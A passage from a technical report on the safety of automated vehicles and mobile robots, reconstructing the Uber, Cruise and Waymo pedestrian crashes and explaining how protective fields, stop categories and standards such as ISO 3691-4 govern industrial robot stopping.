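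The estimates are weakest for children, who are most at risk. Injury data for children are scarce, so the percentages come from adult data scaled to a child's body, and only one child size was tested. The tests could not assess internal brain injuries, and chest compression is a poor measure of organ damage. For some head injuries, the simulations gave less reassuring results than the dummy tests. They predicted a 5 percent risk of skull fracture at 1.41 m/s for children aged 3 to 12, and concussion in the smallest children even from a robot moving at 0.15 m/s, apparently with the child walking into it.

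The tests also represent women and older people poorly, because the only adult dummy was modelled on an average-sized man. Paez-Granados and Billard cite fracture data suggesting that, compared with men under 40, the risk of a broken shinbone is 1.68 times as high for women under 40 and men over 70, and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. These factors would raise the risk at 1.5 m/s from 15 percent to between 25 and 28 percent. Older people are also more likely than younger adults to fall after the same collision.

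## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators use a vehicle's recorded data to work out why it did not stop before injuring someone. Public records are much more complete for driverless cars than for delivery robots, and the most detailed reconstruction is of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

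The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman at each moment. NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the other distances are calculated from the recorded speeds.

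| Seconds before impact | Distance left (m) | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 | 72 | Other | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 80 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 74 | 72 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 | 72 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
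| 2.6 | 50 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 48 | 72 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | 70 | Other | Standing still, partly in the path; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 22 | 70 | Bicycle | In the path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 4 | 65 | Bicycle | Alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | Under 1 | 63 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

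Radar detected the woman at 107 metres, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software tracked an object at her position until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

Without those positions, the software predicted each object's motion from its class. It treated an "other" object as stationary and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as travelling along that lane. Neither prediction matched her path across the road. A person walking across a road moves about 1.5 metres in a second, so one second of retained history would have shown that she was crossing. The effect was much like a tracker repeatedly losing a person and restarting from zero velocity, although here the detections never stopped.

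At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to pass to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. The object was a woman walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was heading.

Even with correct classification, Uber's software might not have predicted the crossing. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a marked crossing, and could predict such a crossing only from a steady series of detections all classified as "pedestrian". Yet Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from marked crossings, and the operators told NTSB that they had encountered people doing so.

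### What earlier braking would have done

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

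If the hazard was still there after the delay, the software braked only if it could avoid the collision within its two limits. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. With four metres left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Light braking would have been enough at first. To stop in time, the SUV needed a steady deceleration of about 1.8 m/s² if braking began 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 2.7 m/s² if it began 3.9 seconds before. The next table covers later starts. Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, and the "full braking" rows assume the brakes need 0.2 seconds to take hold. The other rows assume deceleration starts to build at once.

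| When braking starts | How the car brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds before impact | Within Uber's limits | Stops about 8 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | Full braking | Stops about 3 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | Within Uber's limits | Hits her at about 45 km/h |
| 1.2 seconds | Full braking | Hits her at about 21 km/h |
| 1.2 seconds | Jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | Hits her at about 35 km/h |
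| 1.2 seconds | Within Uber's limits | Hits her at about 51 km/h |
| As it happened | No emergency braking | Hit her at 63 km/h |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 12 km/h, although the delay received much of the attention. The jerk limit mattered more at that point. Deceleration that rises at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left before impact. Such a limit makes ordinary braking comfortable, but in an emergency it further delays hard braking.

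The table is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the woman as standing still in the car's path. Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have delayed the car by about half a second, enough time for her to walk about another 0.7 metres. NTSB reports a simulation in which Volvo modelled its own emergency braking system, which would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, the delay gave her enough time to get clear of the car, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's system, but a track test of the same car model at the same speed also ended in either a miss or a much slower impact.

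### Why neither backup stopped the car

Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from both. Uber's software was then the only automatic system that could brake, and it left emergency braking to the operator.

The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar's first detection, and looked up again with about one second left. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She looked down for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads.

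The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. When police repeated the approach at night, an officer driving at 8 km/h could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, though that officer knew what to look for.

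The car gave no warning when it began to hold back the brakes, but a warning then would have done little to help the operator. She would have had 1.2 seconds to respond, and she needed about one second between looking up and turning the wheel. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, while the software still classified the road as clear.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. The company removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

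Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but by then the company was testing at no more than 40 km/h, where stopping distances are short and fewer situations count as emergencies.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car made its worst error after it had stopped. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

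Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, another news account of the findings, adds that the other car first hit the pedestrian about one car length ahead of the Cruise car. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

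Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. At the distances involved, a full stop is implausible at any normal city speed. For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h that is five metres from a person, takes 0.4 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² still hits the person at about 24 km/h.

The woman fell, and the car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. Most of her body was now outside the lidar's view, with only her legs visible. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove forward about six metres, at 12 km/h, with the woman underneath.

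The car failed to detect someone it had been tracking moments earlier. A track that ends at the front bumper is strong evidence that the person is under the car or very close to it. Taiwo and Ekechi's stop rule likewise treated a person with no position as absent.

Speed and latency hardly mattered here, unlike in Tempe. The car was standing still, so its stopping distance was zero and it had as much time as it needed to determine what it had hit. It started moving again to pull over, which was its way of reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to enter when it cannot safely continue.

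Cruise recalled the software five weeks later. The defect notice, quoted by NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator), says the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should stay where it was, such as when a pedestrian was lying low on the ground in its path. The recall covered 950 vehicles, so the fault was in the design and any of them could have repeated it.

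California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. If that movement is left out, the case looks like an unavoidable collision followed by a correct stop.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Cruise's side. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash and its aftermath using two reports that Cruise commissioned, and the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Still, the findings are easier to believe because they are unfavourable to Cruise and agree with the recall.

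### Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car detected the child at once. The car then braked hard, from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

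These figures allow a rough reconstruction. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it slowed over about 3.6 metres in 0.7 seconds. It needed 4.1 metres to stop, half a metre more than it had. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second. The modelled human brakes about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo, a plausible difference in reaction time that more than doubles the impact speed.

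Approach speed had an equally large effect. If the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance ahead, it would have stopped just short. By the impact-speed formula, braking reduced the square of the Waymo's speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph², and stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225 mph². This result does not depend on how strong the brakes are, provided they work equally well at both speeds.

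Waymo's comparison presumably gives the human driver the same approach speed, so it is evidence that the car reacted faster than a person would have. It doesn't show whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a line of stopped cars outside a school, though the car's approach speed of 17 mph was already well below the posted limit there.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released in March, confirms the speed of 17 mph and adds detail from video. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child got out of the fifth car, went around its front and ran across the road behind the SUV ahead. The Waymo hit the child with its front right corner, on the side away from the queue, so the child had nearly got across.

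The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues from this that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the location does not prove it. The Waymo had just turned at the stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it left the slower zone at 15 mph and travelled five or six metres before reacting to the child, it could have reached 17 mph at an ordinary acceleration of a little over 1 m/s².

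NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened the regulator's own investigation, five days after the crash, into whether the car used appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB's video evidence shows the child between two cars in a queue. A queue outside a school at drop-off time would have given more warning than a single double-parked car, because children may get out of any car in it.

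NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause, and neither agency's published findings confirm the impact speed or the comparison with a human driver. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, also lists 6 mph, but Waymo supplied that figure too.

NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. According to NTSB, it stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. In the Cruise crash, the car moved off because of its own mistaken classification.

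### Delivery robots

Delivery robots can cause injuries, sometimes without touching anyone, even though they weigh far less than cars and move at little more than walking pace. In October 2026, a robot operated by Starship misread a crossing signal in Tallinn, Estonia. A bus braked, and up to nine people on board were hurt.

The robot's stopping distance was irrelevant in this case. At 6 km/h, a robot takes about 4.2 seconds to cross a road seven metres wide, and a bus at 40 km/h travels 47 metres in that time. If the bus is closer than that when the robot sets off, the driver may have to brake.

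How hard the driver can safely brake depends on the passengers. With one second to react, the bus needs about 23 metres to stop at 5 m/s² and about 52 metres at 1.5 m/s², a rate that standing passengers could more easily withstand. Under passive friendly safety, which requires a robot to leave others enough room to stop, 23 metres would be enough if the designer assumed the bus's strongest braking. The bus would miss the robot, but its passengers could still fall.

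In another case, a delivery robot reversed into an employee of Arizona State University. This could happen because a sensor did not cover the area behind the robot, a detector missed the person, or a planner did not act on a correct detection. Identifying the cause would require the robot's recorded data. Whatever the cause, a reversing robot needs as much clear distance behind it as it normally needs in front. A proof that makes the robot responsible only for what is in its forward view does not cover reversing.

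The two robots that hit glass bus shelters in Chicago failed at the first step, perception, because their sensors did not detect the glass. If the remote operator checking the robot in the second collision was relying on its cameras, the operator probably had the same difficulty detecting the glass.

### Where the chain failed

| Case | Had the vehicle detected the person or object? | First known error | Time left to correct it |
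|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes | Discarded motion history, wrong predicted path | About 5 seconds |
| San Francisco, after the first stop | Only before the impact | Wrong type of collision | No limit while the car stood still |
| Santa Monica | Yes | None established; approach speed under investigation | Under a second of braking |
| Tallinn | Not known for the bus | Misread signal | No limit while the robot waited at the kerb |
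| Arizona | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Chicago shelters | No | Missed glass | Not known |

In all three car crashes, the vehicle had detected the person before it hit them. A benchmark that scores detections frame by frame would have given little warning of any of them. Uber's detector would have scored lower for its changing labels, but the score would not have shown that each change erased the record of the woman's motion. Exponent found no fault in Cruise's detection before the impact.

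Faster computing would have helped noticeably only in Santa Monica, where a tenth of a second made the difference between a collision and a near miss. In Tempe, the software had several seconds to respond but responded badly. In San Francisco and Tallinn, the vehicle could have stayed where it was until it had better information. Even a careful latency budget therefore covers only some of the ways a perception error can injure someone.

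The Tempe crash also shows that measures against unnecessary stops can be dangerous. Uber's delay served the same purpose as the confirmation rules in trackers and safety scanners, but it was cruder. Waiting for a second scan delays a scanner's response by 40 milliseconds. Uber's software waited one second, long enough for the car to travel 19 metres at its speed, even though it had already tracked the same object for more than four seconds.

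### What the cases cannot show about frequency

These cases are on record because someone was hurt or the collision was conspicuous. Errors that cause no harm usually go unreported. Uber's software may have discarded the tracking history of many other people crossing roads who avoided being hit because they walked a little faster or the operator was more attentive. Federal investigators also do not examine cases in which a car stops in time for a child outside a school.

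Uber's earlier crash record gave little indication of the danger. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode during the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. Anyone ranking risks by these counts would have put being hit from behind first, which might even have seemed a reason to make the cars brake less readily.

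A single death is also weak evidence of how often fatal crashes occur. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and one fatal crash in that many trips is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 trips to one in two million. That range is probably too high, because the route attracted attention only after the crash.

Waymo's mileage is better known. NHTSA put it at 100 million miles by July 2025, growing by about two million a week, which suggests roughly 150 million by the day of the Santa Monica crash. But most of those miles were presumably nowhere near a school at drop-off time. The relevant figure is how often the cars pass stopped vehicles with children around them. NHTSA has asked for part of this information. The questions reproduced in Waymo's reply include how many times each car has driven through a school zone.

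The cases also do not represent robots in general. They happened on public streets and a university campus, where there are bystanders, cameras and police. When a warehouse vehicle hits a worker on private property, the only detailed record may be the employer's. The prominence of cars in this evidence therefore does not show that warehouse vehicles are safer.

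## Certified protective stops on industrial mobile robots

Warehouse and factory robots usually have a safety laser scanner, which stops the robot when anything enters its protective field. The navigation software plans the robot's path but cannot override the stop.

The example vehicle in *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the safety-controls maker Pilz, uses one scanner for both navigation and protective stops. The navigation software, which has no safety rating, uses the scanner's measurements to build maps and steer around obstacles. The scanner checks the protective field separately. If the camera software fails to recognise a crouching worker, the robot may drive towards them, but it still stops when the scanner's beam hits part of their body inside the field.

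### Fields that change with speed and steering

A field long enough for full speed would stop a slow robot well short of every shelf or charging station it approached. The scanner therefore stores several fields, and a safety controller switches between them according to wheel speed.

The table shows how long these fields would have to be for the example robot, which brakes at 1.5 m/s². It uses the worst-case response time of 0.21 seconds from the scanner's latency budget and leaves out safety margins.

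| Speed (m/s) | Field length, person standing (m) | Field length, person approaching at 1.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 3.0 |

Switching fields makes the stop depend on the speed measurement. If a faulty sensor reported 0.75 m/s while the robot was travelling at 1.5 m/s, the field for a standing person would be only 35 centimetres long. The robot would travel 32 centimetres before its brakes took hold, and would hit the person at almost full speed. Designers therefore often measure speed with two separate sensors and stop the robot if the readings disagree. The controller also triggers a stop if the robot exceeds the maximum speed for the active field.

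The longer field has to be active before the robot speeds up and stay active until the robot has actually slowed down.

When a robot turns, a straight protective field doesn't cover all the floor the robot will cross. Over 1.07 metres of a curve with a two-metre radius, the robot moves 28 centimetres sideways, so a field only just as wide as the robot would miss a strip on the inside of the turn. The controller can use the steering angle, or the difference in speed between the left and right wheels, to select a field that widens towards the turn.

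Many robots also have a warning field that extends beyond the protective field. An object in the warning field makes the robot slow down, so it needs only a shorter protective field and may not have to stop. If the example robot slows from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s at 0.5 m/s², it travels 2.0 metres while reacting and slowing. If it has protective fields only for those two speeds, the longer one stays active until the robot has finished slowing, so the warning field has to reach about 3.1 metres. With many protective fields for closely spaced speeds, 2.4 metres would be enough. The warning field does not have to be a safety function, because the protective field still stops the robot if the slowdown fails.

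### Calculating the length of a field

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 13855, covers how far from a hazard a sensor has to detect a person. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the main formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

The table explains the symbols and gives values for the example robot at 1.5 m/s. The values for DDS and Z are illustrative.

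| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Separation distance: the minimum distance between the point of detection and the hazard | To be calculated |
| K | Speed at which a person approaches | 1.6 m/s |
| T | Overall system response time: from triggering the sensor until the danger has ended | 1.21 s |
| DDS | How far part of the body can get past the sensor before triggering it | 0.85 m |
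| Z | Supplements for effects such as measurement error, reflections and weakening brakes | 0.10 m |

This T includes braking, unlike the response time in the earlier formulas. Here it is 0.21 seconds of response plus 1.0 second of braking. K is 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If the calculation with 2.0 m/s gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the distance may not go below 500 millimetres.

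For a fixed machine that takes 1.21 seconds to stop, the formula gives 2.9 metres. A mobile robot also moves towards the person while it stops, so the 2024 edition includes a dynamic distance for mobile machines:

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

SM = v₀T − (d/2)tₘ² + (a/2)t²

SM is the distance the machine travels before it stops. The machine's starting speed is v₀, its deceleration is d and its possible acceleration is a. The time tₘ relates to mechanical inertia and is essentially the braking time for a robot, while t is the response time of the safety control system. If the example robot is not accelerating, SM is 1.07 metres and the field must be 3.95 metres long. Without DDS and Z, the field length is 3.0 metres, as in the table of field lengths.

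This version applies when a person's direction of approach is unknown, and the standard has a separate calculation for known directions. An ordinary protective field detects only that something is there, so the designer has to assume the person is walking straight at the robot.

The formula for SM, as Pilz prints it, seems to give too short a distance for a robot that is speeding up. If the example robot is accelerating at 1 m/s² when someone enters the field, it reaches 1.71 m/s before it starts braking. It travels 1.31 metres in all, but the formula gives only 1.07 metres. The missing 24 centimetres come from the extra speed the robot has when braking starts. A designer can avoid the problem by setting v₀ to the highest speed the robot could reach before it brakes.

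The designer can calculate T or measure it, using the highest of ten measurements. If one stop in 50 were unusually long, ten tests would miss it about four times in five. The supplements in Z cover some of this uncertainty. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) lists additional distances for measurement tolerances among the significant changes in the new edition.

### Three ways to stop the motors

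IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, sorts stops into three categories. Many motor drives have a built-in safety function for each.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Safe torque off (STO) | A fault in the drive, which might not brake properly |
| 1 | The motors slow the robot, then lose power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | A protective stop with a tall or loose load |
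| 2 | The motors slow the robot and stay powered | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | A short wait while someone crosses the aisle |

Safe torque off does not brake the robot. If rolling resistance slowed the example robot at 0.2 m/s², it would coast for 5.6 metres from 1.5 m/s. The robot therefore needs mechanical brakes that engage when they lose power. In a common design, a spring presses the brake closed and an electromagnet holds it open while the robot drives, so a broken cable or a flat battery stops the robot.

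Such a brake usually engages with its full force, which may tip the robot over or make the load slide. A category 1 stop avoids this by letting the motors slow the robot at a rate the load can withstand. But the motors may fail to slow the robot. If they fail and the drive waits one second before cutting the power, the example robot could travel 1.5 metres at full speed before the mechanical brakes engage. A drive that monitors the deceleration can cut the power much sooner.

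After a category 2 stop, the drive checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power.

Cutting power is not safe for every robot. A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall on someone when its motors lose power, so it has to reach a stable position first.

### Restarting after a stop

According to *LD series main safety functions*, part of the manual for a family of mobile robots, someone has to press a button on the robot after an emergency stop before the motors get power again. After a protective stop triggered by the scanners, power returns automatically after two seconds.

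The definitions in ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, allow automatic restart only once the conditions that stopped the vehicle have cleared. This is reasonable when someone has walked across the aisle, but a person can be outside the protective field and still be in danger. For example, a worker leaning over the robot to straighten its load may be standing beside the forward field. If the robot then accelerates from rest at 1 m/s², it moves half a metre in the first second.

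Automatic restart is even riskier after a collision, because the person the robot hit may be lying under it or pressed against it, outside the scanner's view. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved off in this situation. Requiring someone to inspect the area before the robot restarts would reduce the risk.

### What ISO 3691-4 requires

ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse mobile robots. Its requirements take precedence over those of a general standard, such as ISO 13855, where the two differ.

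ISO 3691-4's requirement for detecting people is less strict than the calculation above. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a certification body, explains that a truck has to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person. The scope of the 2020 edition excluded people who approached the truck or stepped sideways into its path. The 2023 edition no longer lists this exclusion, but ISO 13855 is not among its normative references, the standards whose content it makes compulsory.

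With the example's supplement of 10 centimetres, a field sized for a standing person would be about 1.2 metres long instead of 3.95. If someone walked straight at the robot, it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when they collided. The closing speed would be 2.8 m/s, not far below the speed of the fastest crash tests with the child dummy.

A four-metre field would prevent that collision, but it would also stop the robot for almost everyone in the aisle. The shorter field is much easier to justify in the aisle, where trained workers will usually step aside, than at a blind corner, where neither the worker nor the robot has time to react.

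The rules for braking have become stricter. The older European standard, EN 1525, required the detection system to produce a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop, so the manufacturer has to assess the sensor and brakes together. This matters because in NIST's tests, one vehicle coasted past the test piece even though its scanner had triggered the stop correctly.

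The standard also sets a minimum performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), for each safety function. The 2020 edition lists 27 such functions, including these:

| Safety function | Minimum performance level |
|---|---|
| Detecting people | d |
| Controlling the brakes | d |
| Emergency stop | d |
| Detecting excessive speed | c |
| Controls that drive the robot only while someone holds them | c |
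| Controlling the parking brake | b |
| Handling loads | b, often higher after a risk assessment |

TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition sets no level for steering. But if the steering angle selects the protective field, an error in that angle can leave a person outside the field. In that case, the angle measurement should presumably be as reliable as the detection function that depends on it.

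Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) lists detailed requirements for the active detection field among the main changes in the standard's 2023 edition, but lists no change to these levels. The new edition also describes the conditions under which robots may drive faster in restricted zones, which are enclosed areas that keep out unauthorised people.

Intertek, another certification body, warns manufacturers in *A Robust Safety Case Depends on Correctly Aligning ISO 3691-4, ISO 12100* (2026) not to treat the listed performance levels as sufficient. They must also assess the risks of the particular site using the general method in ISO 12100. Intertek's example is slopes and slippery floors, which lengthen stopping distances and may call for a higher performance level for braking or speed monitoring. A higher level makes brake failure less likely but does not shorten the stopping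 distance, so the robot also needs a longer protective field or a lower speed.

### What performance level d means

ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would keep the safety function from working when someone needs it. Level d covers rates of at least 0.1 but less than 1 dangerous failure per million hours. Level c covers higher rates, up to 3 per million hours, and level e covers rates below 0.1.

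The scanners and circuits that detect people on the LD series have a calculated dangerous failure rate of 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 1.6 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would have about four such failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a failure could only cause an injury if a person got in the robot's way before someone noticed the fault.

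Engineers calculate these rates from the design by considering how long the components are likely to last, how many faults the system detects by itself, and how likely one cause is to disable both channels of a duplicated circuit. The LD series detects people through two channels, so one can still trigger the stop if the other fails.

The dangerous failure rate has to cover the whole safety function, from the scanner to the brakes. Suppose the scanner, the safety controller and the brake circuit each have a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each part reaches performance level d on its own, but the robot can stop only if all three work, so their rates add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level c. Intertek names overreliance on certified components as a common weakness in manufacturers' safety arguments.

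Performance level d limits equipment failures, such as a relay that sticks or an output that stays on. It does not guarantee that the robot will detect every person. A working scanner will always miss an arm above its beam, and this does not count as a failure.

Such misses could outnumber equipment failures. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour, and in one encounter in 10,000 the part of the body in danger is outside the scan plane. That is one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate for performance level d. These encounter figures are invented, but they show why a good performance level cannot make up for a badly placed scanner.

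### The draft revision and the American standard

DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) lists a draft revision of ISO 3691-4 dated June 2026. Public comment on the draft closed on 9 September, and the final text may differ from it.

The proposed scope in BSI's *Industrial trucks* defines a driverless truck more narrowly, as one that has at least three wheels, carries or moves loads, and remains stable without power. This rules out robots that have to balance.

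The scope also excludes three subjects that matter more as robots become more autonomous: protection against corruption (including tampering with safety software or data), the supervisory function through which people oversee robots remotely, and "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The draft gives artificial intelligence as an example of the last, but the phrase could be read to cover only software that keeps learning after installation. It is therefore unclear whether the draft covers a fixed neural network that detects people. If the exclusion applies, manufacturers would have to deal with the resulting hazards through their general risk assessment or other standards, including those for learned perception discussed in the section on independent checks.

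In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 divides responsibility for industrial mobile robots among three groups. According to ANSI, the national standards institute, Part 1 (2020, reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes) applies to the manufacturer, Part 2 (2023) covers robots adapted to a particular application and site, and Part 3 (2026) describes what users must do to operate the robots safely.

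This division suits protective fields because no single group has all the information needed to size them. The manufacturer knows the brakes and the scanner but may not know how slippery the floor is. Part 1 therefore requires the manufacturer to document the environment in which the robot's risk is acceptable. The installer can compare the site with this description, and the user has to keep the site consistent with it. A field sized for dry concrete may be too short if the user later moves the robot to a damp loading bay.

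A separate international standard for industrial mobile robots is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* excludes trucks covered by ISO 3691-4 and robots that balance actively, for which there is a separate proposal.

### Objects outside the scan plane

The physical tests showed how a flat scan near the floor can miss a raised forklift fork or the front of a carried ladder. The robot's own load can cause a similar problem. ISO 3691-4 defines the robot's path as the area swept by the truck, its load and any trailers. If a load extends 30 centimetres beyond the front of the chassis, the field has to be 30 centimetres longer, and it also has to be wider if the load sticks out at the side, especially in turns.

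Certifying the scanner does not solve this, because IEC 61496-3, which IEC (2025) recently revised, covers the design, construction and testing of safety scanners but not the size or shape of the detection zone. The designer has to choose a zone that covers the people and objects at a particular site. Pilz also warns that some objects in a plant may be undetectable, which would limit the protection.

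Scanners with a three-dimensional detection zone can reduce the gap, and ISO 13855 now covers them. Without these scanners, the user can keep forks lowered, fit guards below tabletops that a robot might approach, or route robots away from places where people reach across their path.

### Narrow aisles and muted fields

A robot cannot use a protective field wider than its aisle, because the racks would trigger a stop. A narrower field covers less of the space beside the robot's path, where a worker may be standing with nowhere to go.

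In an example from Pilz, a robot has to pass a person in an aisle. With at least 500 millimetres of clearance on each side, the robot may drive around the person, although it may have to slow down and switch to smaller fields. If the gap between the robot and the wall is between 100 and 500 millimetres, that part of the aisle becomes an operating hazard zone, where the robot has to stay below 1.2 m/s and the user has to add warnings and signs. If there is no room for a permitted detour, the robot has to stop.

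A site can mark out several hazard zones and accept slower traffic, or let robots drive at full speed and stop whenever someone is in the way. This choice affects productivity as well as safety.

In some tasks, such as driving right up to a conveyor, even a small field would stop the robot. The control system can then mute the field, which means it automatically and temporarily suspends the safety function. Muting differs from an override, which a person activates. It is also part of the approved design, unlike the unauthorised bypassing of safeguards covered in the next section.

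According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition allows a truck with muted detection to travel at up to 0.3 m/s if it has at least 500 millimetres of clearance around it. The area counts as an operating hazard zone and needs floor markings or extra warnings. The truck may restart automatically in some of these zones, but only if a risk assessment shows that this is acceptable.

The low speed makes a bumper useful. If the controller and brakes take 0.12 seconds to respond, the example robot travelling at 0.3 m/s moves about 7 centimetres after its bumper triggers, and a soft bumper can compress that far. At 1.2 m/s the robot would move 62 centimetres, far more than most bumpers could absorb.

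Without a working bumper, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s is still dangerous to someone with a wall behind them. By the simple spring calculation used earlier, an unpadded 600 kg robot that did not brake would press on an adult's chest with almost 1,200 newtons, while the clamping limit in the draft specification was 140 newtons. The half-metre clearance is therefore an important part of the protection, and a pallet left beside the path can take up that space.

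Muting also has to end when the robot leaves the conveyor. If a faulty position signal keeps the field muted, the robot could drive into the aisle without protection. Linking the muted state to the 0.3 m/s speed limit reduces the harm, because the robot cannot reach full speed until the field is active again.

### Public places

The current edition of ISO 3691-4 does not cover hazards from trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness. The draft revision keeps this limit, and R15.08 is also meant mainly for workplaces where people have learned how to behave around the robots. A supermarket or hospital cannot rely on visitors knowing that a robot may restart by itself or that its scanner covers only a thin layer above the floor.

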